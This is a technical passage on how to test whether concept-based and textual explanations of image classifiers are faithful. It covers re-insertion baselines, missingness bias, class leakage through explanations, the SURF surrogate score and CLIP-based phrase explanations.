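Other parts of a network can offset a removal. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They weakened the components that contributed most to the verdict and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose (the amount of change applied), and 52 of those counteracted the signal. They counteracted it less as it weakened, so the output fell by less than the removed signal had contributed. If image classifiers contain similar components, deleting a feature at an early layer will understate its importance. The proportional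 response held only for doses between −1 and 1, so a dose of −3, like zero in the tiger example, falls outside the range where the response can be predicted.

With image inputs, the reaction to removal is often a bias towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure this missingness bias by removing features at random and comparing how often the classifier predicts each class:

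missingness bias = KL(class frequencies after removal ‖ class frequencies before)

If a classifier predicts tiger and lion equally often on complete pictures but lion 90 per cent of the time after removal, the bias is 0.37. An evaluator can compute the same measure for internal features by re-inserting random subsets. Some of the bias may be unavoidable, because a classifier that has lost the class information still has to predict something.

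A network's reaction to altered pixels can make a score useless for comparing explanations. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) compared heatmaps with random maps on four image networks. On all four, deleting pixels often failed to separate the heatmaps from the random maps, and replacing pixels with the mean often failed on the convolutional networks. Random deletions also changed the predictions, even when most of the picture was still visible.

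### Replacing features with noise and counting bits

Information-bottleneck attribution uses noise as the baseline and lets an optimiser decide how much of each feature to replace. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) introduced it for intermediate layers, so it applies directly to internal features. Each feature R becomes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise. Here λ is the share of the feature that gets through, not a dose: 1 keeps the feature intact and 0 replaces it completely. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) states the objective as maximising

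I(Y, Z) − β I(R, Z)

The first term is the information Z carries about the target output Y, and the second is the information Z carries about the original features. A larger β removes more of the information about the original features.

The noise has the same mean and variance as the features it replaces. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) explains that this preserves the magnitude of the next layer's input when noise replaces the features completely. The magnitude is preserved less well when the replacement is partial. At λ = 0.5, the variance of the mixture Z is half that of the original features R, because the features and the noise are independent. Drawing noise separately for each feature also breaks the correlations between features, so the vector may be unusual even if every entry is within its normal range.

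The second term can be expressed in bits. If a feature is r standard deviations from its mean and the noise is normally distributed, the KL divergence between Z and pure noise is

bits = [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] / (2 ln 2)

This amount of information is zero at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.46 bits for a feature at its mean and 1.18 bits for a feature two standard deviations from its mean. It grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify.

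This count doesn't distinguish texture from stripes. Only the first term of the objective refers to the class, so the bits measure how much information the optimiser let through, and re-insertion tests whether that was enough. A count of zero doesn't prove that the classifier normally ignores a feature. *Restricting the Flow* notes that the classifier might still use information from an area with a zero count when no noise is added. For example, if two stripe detectors are redundant, the optimiser could suppress one that the classifier usually relies on.

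The result also depends on the settings. According to *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), sampling the noise makes the explanation partly random, and different values of β can produce entirely different explanations. *TIB* (2026) trains a second branch to predict the noise variance for each image. This may suit some images better, but the evaluator then has to check another trained component.

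### Class information that enters through the explanation

An explainer usually has access to the predicted class, and its choice of features can reveal that class. Suppose it keeps only stripes when the prediction is tiger and only mane when the prediction is lion, with a baseline of zero. Both pictures then keep their predictions. If we instead keep only stripes in the lion picture, the vector is (0, 1, 0) and the head predicts tiger with a margin of 3. The choice of feature therefore determines the predicted class, whichever picture the feature comes from. With a baseline of 1.5, the lion picture is still classified as lion, by a margin of 1.5, so a better baseline removes this particular leak.

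*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case in text. An explainer highlights a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. Every review contains both marks, so the presence of either is no evidence of the review's class, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the class from which mark is highlighted.

A dictionary of concepts can leak the class in the same way. CRAFT and FACE extract a separate set of concepts for each class, so the rebuilt features depend on which class's dictionary the evaluator uses. Suppose the tiger dictionary contains a single direction, (10, 2, 1). The closest reconstruction of the lion picture (10, 1, 2) is then (9.90, 1.98, 0.99), which the head classifies as tiger by a margin of 2.97. The head will classify every picture rebuilt from this dictionary as tiger. A high insertion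 score after one or two concepts, like FACE's on ImageNet, could therefore come partly from the dictionary rather than the picture.

A decoder trained on class labels, like the 2018 explainer's, can also add class information by learning to produce whatever vector makes the frozen head output the correct class. Some learned decoders score well even with random concepts.

Re-insertion scores are most clearly misleading when the explanation contains the prediction itself. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) discusses this problem in a method that compresses a layer's features Z into a few explanation features E(Z). A linear function of these features has to reproduce the classifier's output ŷ. The easiest solution is to set E(Z) = ŷ, which predicts the output perfectly but explains nothing.

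Re-insertion wouldn't detect this solution. In the tiger example, the explanation could consist of the margin alone, which is 3. A decoder can turn it into the vector (0, 0.5, −0.5), which has the same margin, and the same rule works for every picture. The cosine with the original features is only 0.07, so a similarity score does detect the error here.

The paper's solution, the sparse reconstruction autoencoder, also requires the explanation features to rebuild part of Z. For each entry k of Z, the training objective adds a penalty proportional to

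log(1 + q × mean squared error of entry k)

where q sets the scale. The logarithm grows slowly, so the network can give up on some entries and rebuild others well. Rebuilding all of them would fill the explanation with information irrelevant to the prediction. Another term discourages the explanation features from overlapping.

This rules out a feature that only copies the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that each feature represents a single concept. Suppose half the pictures of a class contain A, the other half contain B, and either is enough for the classifier to recognize the class. A single feature meaning "A or B" then predicts the class perfectly and satisfies the overlap term. The paper reports such a case with downy woodpeckers, where one feature marked the red spot on the male's head and a different area on the female.

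### When any explanation is sufficient

Even without a leak, an explanation can pass a sufficiency test without providing any information about the classifier. Weinbauer and colleagues distinguish sufficiency from deletion sufficiency. An explanation is sufficient if the classifier assigns the same class to every instance that contains it. It is deletion sufficient if removing any other parts of the original instance leaves the class unchanged. Re-insertion tests something closer to deletion sufficiency.

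A deletion-sufficient explanation always exists, because the complete instance is one. But the test for deletion sufficiency can be uninformative, because every part of an instance passes it if the class is monotone. A class is monotone if removing parts never takes an instance out of it. For example, deleting connections from a graph without cycles can't create a cycle, so any part of such a graph, even a single node, is a deletion-sufficient explanation of "no cycles".

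The theorems about when sufficient explanations don't exist concern data such as graphs and text, where one instance can be part of another. Images of a fixed size always have a sufficient explanation, because the complete image is one. But the argument about monotone classes extends to re-insertion if we treat a vector with some features set to zero as part of the original vector.

Suppose a tumour detector has only non-negative features, each of which raises the tumour score, and predicts "healthy" when they are all zero. Removing features from a healthy scan can never change the prediction, so every explanation of "healthy" passes the re-insertion test, including an empty one. If 90 per cent of the test scans are healthy, an explainer that fails on every tumour still scores 90 per cent. Reporting the score for each class separately, and the score of the empty set, would reveal the failure.

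### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies come from tests that remove pixels or words. ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019) retrains the classifier on inputs with the important features removed. If accuracy still falls, unfamiliar inputs are probably not the reason. But retraining takes a lot of compute and replaces the classifier we want to explain. For internal features, it would mean training a new head on the remaining features, which is a probe. The retrained model may also learn the class from the pattern of removed features, so this remedy for the first error can cause the second.

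ROAD, from 2022, keeps the classifier frozen and fills in the removed pixels so that the mask is hard to see. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, credit it with showing that the shape of a mask leaks class information. Applying this idea to internal features would mean predicting the removed features from the retained ones. That would make the feature vector more realistic, but if two features both detect stripes and we remove one, it would also restore that one from the other. This is acceptable for measuring what information the retained features carry, but not for testing whether the removed detector mattered.

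F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier on random removals and then limits how much the test removes at once. Because the training doesn't use the explanation, the classifier can't learn the explainer's selection pattern. An evaluator could fine-tune a head on random subsets of internal features in the same way, but would then no longer be testing the original weights.

Generative replacement fills the removed region with plausible content. Cohen and colleagues use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the 10 to 50 per cent of a picture that a heatmap marks as most important, so that it shows the class the classifier ranked second. The heatmap gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class, and gets less if a new heatmap for that class highlights areas outside both the repainted area and the regions that already supported the class. This score separated real heatmaps from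 random ones more consistently than deletion did.

The generator can't draw every class, so Cohen and colleagues tested only classes it could draw. When it repaints more than half the picture, it often just adds another object. Their rankings agreed better with people's preferences, but this is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev apply generative replacement to the internal features of detectors of unusual events in video, not image classifiers. They convert a video's features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, remove part of the graph, and generate new features from the rest. For one dataset and encoder, regenerating the features from the complete graph changed the scores of six frozen detectors by at most 0.3 points, so the detectors handled generated features well.

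The generator can create the effect it is supposed to measure. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained it to make the altered features differ from the originals, removing random parts of the graph lowered one detector's score by 42 points, while removing the outcomes did not lower it. Their preferred version trains the generator only to reconstruct features, but it still relies on a graph encoder whose training treats normal and anomalous videos differently, so class labels helped shape the intervention. They therefore don't interpret the score change as the effect of removing a concept.

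MCal, from Sridhar and colleagues, is the remedy that takes the least compute. It leaves the classifier frozen and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its logits z. It fits W and b so that corrected predictions on incomplete inputs come close to the classifier's predictions on the complete ones. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of features removed, because the bias grows with that share.

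MCal needs only logits, so an evaluator could apply it to re-insertion, but Sridhar and colleagues tested it only on inputs. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, which makes overfitting likely unless the evaluator simplifies W. The correction may also amplify weak signals in the logits that wouldn't have affected the original classifier's prediction, so a corrected score is closer to a probe's score than to an ordinary re-insertion score.

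### Why the choice of layer matters

Replacing features with those from a matched image avoids most unusual values without training a generator. *Inference Dynamics* uses this method to measure how long a visual cue remains removable. At each layer, it takes the features at the cue's position from the copy without the cue, puts them into the original, and runs the remaining layers. The score is

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit of the copy)

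If removing a cue from the image lowers the logit from 4 to 1, but replacing the features at the cue's position in some layer lowers it only to 3.4, withdrawability is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Most of the cue's effect remains, even though the replacement features come from an image without the cue.

The study tested ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on two datasets with misleading cues, such as land or water behind a bird. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases, withdrawability fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers. The median case reached this point 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network. A deletion test at a late layer could therefore suggest that the classifier ignores the background, even though the same test at an early layer shows that the classifier depends on it.

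Part of this result follows from the method. A transformer has a summary vector that doesn't belong to any position in the image, and the study never replaces it. If the classification head uses only that vector, replacing the other features at the last layer can't change the prediction. But ResNet-50 has no such vector and gave similar results, so the summary vector can't fully explain the result.

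The finding applies to removal at particular positions. Removing a concept's direction across the whole grid would also remove influence that has moved elsewhere in the image, but not influence that later layers have converted into other directions. Removing the direction at an early layer reduces this problem but leaves more of the network to be affected by an unusual vector, so it makes sense to test at several depths.

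### Controls that expose each error

| Control | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|
| Keep or remove random sets of the same size | They score about as well as the chosen features |
| Apply the selection made for one picture to a picture of another class | The prediction follows the selection |
| Rebuild a picture with another class's concepts | The prediction changes to that class |
| Repeat the test with several baseline values | The ranking of explanations changes |

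Random sets should match the important features in how much they change the vector, as well as in number. Ten random features may change the vector much less than the ten most important ones because their values are smaller. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore also report the size of the change. Removing random parts of the graph moved the features slightly further than removing the outcomes, with median cosine similarities to the complete version of 0.955 and 0.977, respectively. The detectors lost 5.8 points on average when the outcomes were removed and nothing when random parts were, so the size of the change can't explain the difference.

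Shuffled selections work best with pairs of pictures from different classes. If the stripes concept, chosen for a tiger picture, also makes the classifier label a lion picture as a tiger, the score reflects the selection. The test with another class's concepts checks the dictionary in the same way. A lion picture rebuilt from a good set of tiger concepts should either be a poor reconstruction or still be classified as a lion, not as a tiger. If an explanation uses a trained decoder, the evaluator can also give the decoder concept values from a different picture and check that the prediction changes accordingly.

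Different baselines can give different scores, but they should support the same conclusion. In the time-series study, which tested recordings of epileptic seizures, two ways of ranking segments beat a random order by a small margin with both replacements. With equal weights, the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) were 0.751 and 0.763, compared with 0.788 for the random order. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist under which studies would report assumptions such as the choice of baseline with every attribution. For re-insertion, that means stating the baseline value, the layer and whether the evaluator added the residual back.

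## Does the explanation as displayed account for the output?

Even in a carefully controlled re-insertion test, the classifier's own head computes the class scores from a rebuilt vector, often of 2,048 numbers. Kumar and Ahuja object that this credits the explanation with a calculation its reader can't do. The test also doesn't use the importances shown to the reader, so the score would be the same even if those importances were wrong.

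The tiger picture shows how much this can matter. Suppose an explanation gives all three features with their correct values (texture 10, stripes 2 and mane 1), so that re-insertion reproduces the output perfectly, and its importances are total Sobol indices, as in CRAFT. With a linear head, each feature's index is its squared contribution to a logit divided by the sum of all the squared contributions.

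| | Texture | Stripes | Mane | Sum of value × importance | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for tiger | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 2.39 | 4 |
| Importance for lion | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.44 | 1 |

A reader who multiplied each value by its importance and added up the results would expect the classifier to predict "lion". The Sobol indices don't show that stripes count against lion, so the reader adds their contribution instead of subtracting it.

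### Three requirements for the surrogate

To test the explanation itself, Kumar and Ahuja use a surrogate to predict the output from it. They set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, since it stands in for the reader's mental arithmetic.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances, since an error in an unused part can't affect the score.
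- The evaluator should measure its error over all classes.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that ICE's measures and ConceptSHAP's completeness fail all three. Both rely on rebuilding the feature vector, neither uses the importances, and their error measures cover only the true class or the top prediction. Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests because of the problems with baselines and unrealistic vectors.

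### SURF, a score built from the last layer

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), starts from the observation that a linear head already has the form of a concept explanation. If we divide the weights of class c by their length and multiply by it again, the logit becomes

z_c = ‖w_c‖ × (w_c / ‖w_c‖ · h) + b_c

The bracket measures how far the features point in the class's direction, so it acts as the activation of a concept, and the length ‖w_c‖ acts as the concept's importance. For the tiger class, the activation is 1.79 and the length is 2.24, and their product is the logit of 4.

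SURF keeps this form but uses the concepts and importances of the explanation:

ẑ_c = b_c + Σ_k α_{c,k} u_{c,k}

Here u_{c,k} is the activation of the k-th concept for class c, and α_{c,k} is its importance. The surrogate has no weights to train. It also doesn't reconstruct h, so omitting features that don't affect the logits doesn't lower an explanation's score.

SURF developed from a more general score. In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) removed the averaging step before a ResNet-50's last layer, so the layer received the whole grid. Their surrogate weighted each concept by its position in the picture, with different weights for each class. Adding this spatial information reduced the error of every method they tested. Most image networks average over the grid before the last layer, and SURF omits the positions.

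### Why SURF uses two errors

SURF compares the surrogate's output with the classifier's in two ways. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between their logits over all N images and C classes:

MAE = 1/(NC) Σ_x Σ_c |z_c − ẑ_c|

The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the probabilities:

EMD = 1/(2N) Σ_x Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|

When all classes are treated as equally far apart, EMD is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the explanation with the Sobol indices, MAE is 1.53. The probability of tiger falls from 0.953 to 0.486, so EMD is 0.47.

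MAE and EMD each miss errors that the other detects. The size of logits varies from network to network, so it is hard to tell whether an MAE of 2 is large. MAE also averages over all classes, so in a classifier with 101 classes, an error of 10 in the predicted class's logit adds only about 0.1 to the image's MAE, although it could change the prediction. EMD would detect that change, but it gives almost no weight to classes with low probabilities. It also stays at zero if every logit is 10 too high.

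### Random importances and random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja tested the scores on explanations whose order of faithfulness they already knew. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object, and explained its last layer in three ways. The first explanation was perfect because it used the classifier's own weights, with one concept per class. The second replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the third also replaced the concept directions with random ones. A good score should be perfect for the first explanation, worse for the second and worst for the third.

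The table gives agreement on the top class, followed by EMD, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's measure can detect random concepts but not random importances, because it doesn't use the importances. That is right for testing whether the concepts contain information about the class. The result is misleading only if someone treats it as evidence about the importances.

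ConceptSHAP's measure ranks worse explanations above better ones. Its network learned to turn activations of random directions into vectors that the head classifies as the original classifier would. The random directions therefore get an EMD of 0.125, lower than that of any real method in the benchmark below. The MAE does reveal the problem, since the logits are off by 168 on average.

The 9 per cent for the perfect explanation is weaker evidence against the measure. The network receives one activation for each class and has to produce a vector that gives the right logit. For the tiger and lion classes, it could multiply the activation by 22.4 and put the result in the texture feature, since both classes give texture a weight of 0.1 and have weight vectors of length 2.24. A similar solution exists for 101 classes as long as their weight vectors are linearly independent. An exact solution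 was therefore possible, but training did not find it. Kumar and Ahuja also trained the network to minimise the logit error, and agreement stayed near 6 per cent for all three explanations.

SURF gets worse at each step, as it should. But its EMD is already 0.862 when only the importances are random, and making the concepts random too adds just 0.02. We therefore can't tell from a high EMD whether the concepts are useless or the importances merely have the wrong size. MAE separates the two cases somewhat better, rising from 2.70 to 3.17 when the concepts are also random.

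### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same classifier. Besides the methods already described, they included CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition and computes their importances from gradients, and HU-MCD, from *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). To make MCD's concepts easier to understand, HU-MCD finds its concepts in image segments produced by the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects.

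Each method found five concepts per class. The last row repeats the random explanation from the previous test, which had one concept per class.

| Method | MAE | EMD | Top-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
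| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Five of the seven methods predict the classifier's top class for at least 90 per cent of images. Only three have a lower logit error than the random explanation. ICE predicts the top class for 98.9 per cent of images, but 63 per cent of the probability would have to move between classes to match the classifier's output. A reader could use ICE to tell which class the classifier ranked first, but not how close the other classes were.

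Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but they don't set a threshold for faithfulness. An EMD of 0.195 is a large error for someone who wants to know the classifier's confidence, though it may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which concepts led to the top class.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the network and the measure. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, the SAE had by far the lowest MAE, 0.47 against 3.58 for ICE. But its sum gave the classifier's top class for only 62.4 per cent of images, against 93.7 per cent for ICE. Kumar and Ahuja call the SAE the most faithful method on this network, but it seems a poor way to explain why the classifier chose its class, because the explanation adds up to a different class for more than a third of the images.

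Results on two further tasks were similarly mixed. In one, a network predicted whether attributes such as a hat were present in portraits from CelebA. MCD's sums gave the right attribute 96.6 per cent of the time and the SAE's 81.9 per cent, while CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were close to guessing. CRAFT scored 19.6 per cent, much worse than guessing, probably because its activations and Sobol indices are never negative. Apart from the bias, their sum can't be negative either, so the surrogate will predict that nearly every attribute is present. Most attributes are absent from most faces, so it will usually be wrong.

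Only two of the methods could be applied to the other network, a transformer that estimated people's ages. The SAE's sums differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

### Why the sums go wrong

One of the two reasons Kumar and Ahuja give for the poor results is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. SURF needs a logit for every class, so it also applies tiger concepts, for example, to pictures of lions, which the method didn't use to find those concepts.

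Suppose again that the tiger dictionary contains only the direction of the tiger picture, (10, 2, 1), and the lion dictionary contains only the direction of the lion picture, (10, 1, 2). Each concept gets the importance that reproduces its own class's logit. On the lion picture, the lion concept gives the correct lion logit of 4. But because of its texture, the lion picture also points almost exactly in the tiger direction, so the tiger concept gives a tiger logit of 3.96 instead of 1. Lion is still the top class, but its probability drops from 0.953 to 0.51. ICE shows the same pattern of high agreement and a large EMD.

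The SAE avoids this problem because it learns a single dictionary from images of all classes. To keep the comparison fair, Kumar and Ahuja gave it 505 units, five for each of the 101 classes, and let five be active at a time. *FaCT* (2025) also shares its concepts across classes, but builds them into a new model instead of explaining a frozen classifier.

An evaluator who tested the tiger concepts only on tigers would miss a dictionary that makes every picture look like a tiger. Readers never see tiger concepts applied to a lion picture, however, because the explanation of a lion picture shows lion concepts. Reporting two errors would be more informative, one for the class whose explanation the reader sees and one for the other classes.

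The second reason is that most methods don't require the concepts' contributions to add up to the logit. ConceptSHAP requires only that the concepts preserve accuracy. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole logit only if the evaluator includes the residual, which Kumar and Ahuja set to zero for MCD and HU-MCD.

The importances themselves may explain more of the differences than either reason suggests. If a method rebuilds the features as a weighted sum of directions v_k and the head is linear, the logit on the rebuilt features is

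w_c · ĥ + b_c = b_c + Σ_k u_k (w_c · v_k)

The correct multiplier for each concept is therefore w_c · v_k, which makes SURF's sum equal the re-insertion result. Kumar and Ahuja used these multipliers for MCD and HU-MCD. For CRAFT they used Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and were never meant to be multipliers. For ICE they used TCAV scores, which are fractions of images. It is less clear which importances they used for the SAE, since its units come with none.

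The benchmark therefore compares kinds of importance as well as sets of concepts. An evaluator could separate the two by running SURF twice, once with the displayed importances and once with w_c · v_k. If the error stays high in the second run, the problem is in the concepts. In the tiger example, the correct multipliers are the class weights, and replacing the Sobol indices with them reduces both errors to zero without changing any concept. This check is useful for methods such as FACE, because the penalty that Bhusal and colleagues added concerns only the head's output on the rebuilt features and does not tie the Sobol indices to the logits.

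### How the number of concepts changes the order

More concepts should account for more of the output, but people can keep only a few items in mind. Developers usually pick the number without testing it, for example 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja instead plotted both errors against the number of concepts. As concepts were added, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved little or got worse on at least one error, while the SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and the point where they level off is a natural choice for the number of concepts.

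The HU-MCD paper claimed an advantage over MCD based on a deletion test. SURF supports this claim only when both methods' explanations have few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful. This doesn't count heavily against HU-MCD, because people are most likely to read short explanations.

Plotting the error against the number of concepts favours the two methods whose concepts are subspaces, because SURF gives each direction within a subspace its own activation and importance. A concept with ten dimensions therefore adds ten products of activation and importance to the sum, while a CRAFT concept adds one. Plotting the error against the number of products would be fairer.

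### Is SURF an absolute measure?

Kumar and Ahuja accept reconstruction error, cross-entropy and KL divergence for comparing SAEs. They argue that a squared error doesn't show how much the output will change and that KL divergence has no intuitive scale, whereas SURF's errors can be interpreted on their own.

Another score, designed for Archetypal SAEs (a variant built to find more stable concepts), takes the highest cosine similarity between each class's weight vector and any concept, then averages over the classes. It considers only the best match for each class, so it doesn't measure what the other concepts add to the logit.

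EMD is easier to interpret than KL divergence, but a small KL divergence still limits how much probability can move. EMD can't exceed √(KL/2), so if the KL divergence is 0.02, at most 10 per cent of the probability moves. A large KL divergence sets no useful limit.

SURF's errors can also vary with the model tested. In a revised preprint, Kumar and colleagues reported the same benchmark on another ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101. MCD's EMD was 0.079, compared with 0.426 in the published version, and they described MCD as the only faithful method.

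The published version used a more accurate classifier, trained with label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small target probability. Label smoothing pushes the logits of the wrong classes close together, which may make them harder to reproduce. Other details may also have changed. But the result for perfect concepts with random importances also rose, from 0.380 to 0.862, so at least part of the change doesn't come from MCD. An EMD is hard to judge without the result of a random explanation on the same classifier.

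The preprint also tested whether explanations hold up when someone manipulates the image. Its authors slightly altered 100 pictures in the way that changed the classifier's probabilities most, and kept the concepts and importances fixed. The logit error rose for all five methods, by 0.34 for MCD and up to 0.73 for ICE. EMD rose significantly only for CDISCO and CRAFT. Users would most want to rely on an explanation when the classifier is under attack, but one that fits ordinary pictures may fit worse then.

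### What a low error can and can't establish

The classifier's own weights get a perfect SURF score with one concept per class, but they explain only that the classifier chose tiger because the picture scored high on "tiger". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of interpretability. *FaCT* likewise warns that its own model's concepts, though faithful by design, may not be interpretable.

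The problem becomes more serious when developers optimise the score. Kumar and colleagues searched for concepts that minimise their surrogate's error and reduced it by at least 30 per cent compared with the best earlier method. These concepts also worked better on unfamiliar data and on manipulated images. But the search did not favour concepts that people recognise, and the paper does not establish whether reducing the error made the concepts harder to interpret.

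SURF also restricts only the last step of the calculation. It accepts the activations as given, regardless of how the explanation method computes them. A method could use a large network to compute each logit, call the result a concept and give it an importance of 1. The sum would be simple and exact, but all the complexity would be in computing the activation, where it would be as inaccessible to the reader as it was in the head.

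The surrogate also doesn't match what a person would do. In the randomisation test, it needs about 200 additions and multiplications, compared with 614,000 for ICE's measure and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's. But with five concepts for each of 101 classes, it has to add 505 products, which a reader is unlikely to do. A typical display also doesn't show the exact activations or the concepts of a hundred other classes. People may instead look at the two or three largest concepts and compare one rival class. A surrogate restricted in the same way would be closer to Kumar and Ahuja's starting requirement.

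Concepts can carry all the class information and still have a high SURF error because their importances are on the wrong scale or their effects aren't additive. In the example with two stripe detectors, the head uses only the larger value. A reader who knows this can predict the logit exactly, but a sum that gives each detector full credit counts the stripes twice.

SURF applies only to a final linear layer, where such interactions can't occur. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers, where CRAFT finds some of its concepts, to future work. At those layers, if the contributions didn't sum to the output, we couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong or the classifier doesn't combine features additively.

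## How are explanations in words scored against the classifier?

SURF tests an explanation's numbers, but readers often want an explanation in words, such as "striped coat". A classifier trained only on images and class labels can't produce such phrases, so another network has to supply them. We then need to check that a phrase describes something the classifier used, and not just something in the picture.

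### Connecting features to words

The link usually comes from CLIP, whose training gives matching pictures and sentences similar embeddings. A classifier's features are in a different space from CLIP's embeddings, but Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a simple map can often translate one into the other:

A(h) = Wh + b

With the classifier frozen, W and b are fitted on ImageNet pictures to bring A(h) as close as possible, in squared distance, to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. For many pairs of networks, the map accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the target embeddings. The similarity between A(h) and the name of an attribute was also used to predict which pictures have that attribute, with an AUROC of 0.8 over 28 attributes. AUROC is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores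 higher than one without it, so 0.5 would be chance. It was highest for parts of objects and lowest for colours.

Text-To-Concept explains a prediction by ranking candidate phrases by the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings and A(h). The result describes the whole image. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows a cat for which Text-To-Concept returns "cushions".

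TEXTER tries to isolate the features behind the decision before looking for words to describe them. It finds the six neurons or SAE units that contribute most to the class logit and generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates them strongly. It then passes this picture through the classifier and the map, and picks the candidate phrases closest to the result. For each prediction, a language model writes 100 short candidates from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes another 30 after seeing the picture.

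### Why similarity to the picture is a poor test

A phrase can be very similar to a picture because it names something visible, whether or not the classifier used it. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, with seeds on the ground, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER produce phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". These would suit many birds, while "orange mottled plumage" is more distinctive of a brambling.

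A distinctive phrase isn't necessarily faithful to the classifier. If most of the training pictures of bramblings showed seeds, a network could have learned to rely on them, just as ACE's basketball classifier may rely on jerseys. We can't tell from the picture which phrase describes what the network used.

CLIP-Score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. The table gives the TEXTER paper's CLIP-Scores for explanations of ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and shows how much the score depends on the image used for comparison.

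| Phrases chosen by | Similarity to original picture | Similarity to concept image |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.3079 | 0.2306 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.3174 | 0.2309 |
| TEXTER | 0.3108 | 0.2376 |

Each method scores highest on the kind of picture it used to select its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues prefer the concept image because it emphasises the features behind the decision, but that choice favours TEXTER. The differences are also small, with random phrases scoring within about 3 per cent of the best method. One likely reason is that the scored text includes the class name, which matches the picture whatever phrases follow it.

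### Why masking the described region doesn't solve the problem

An evaluator can test a phrase against the classifier by masking the image region it refers to and recording how the output changes. *WeNLEX* (2026) does this for chest X-rays. It uses a vision-language model to locate the finding described in the text, then counts how often masking that area changes the classifier's decision.

Masking the region a phrase refers to tests whether that region matters to the classifier, but not whether the described property does. In a picture of a tiger, "striped coat", "orange fur" and "large body" all refer to much the same pixels. Masking those pixels removes all three properties at once, so the phrases get nearly the same score even if the classifier responds only to stripes. Some phrases, such as those describing how two birds interact, have no clear region to mask. The problems with baselines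 and unfamiliar inputs also apply to masked pictures.

The TEXTER paper includes a masking test on PASCAL VOC, whose images often contain several objects. For ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.490 for TEXTER, 0.481 for Text-To-Concept and 0.482 for random phrases. TEXTER's lead is small, and Text-To-Concept did no better than random phrases. The differences may be small partly because the regions overlap, since the random phrases also come from lists written for the predicted classes.

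### FaithTrace: from a phrase to a direction

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, avoid masks by turning each phrase into a direction in the classifier's feature space. Their method, FaithTrace, works as follows:

1. Map the picture's features into CLIP space to get A(h), and scale the result to length 1. Call this â.
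2. Scale the phrase's CLIP embedding to length 1 as well. Call this t̂. The cosine between picture and phrase is s = â · t̂.
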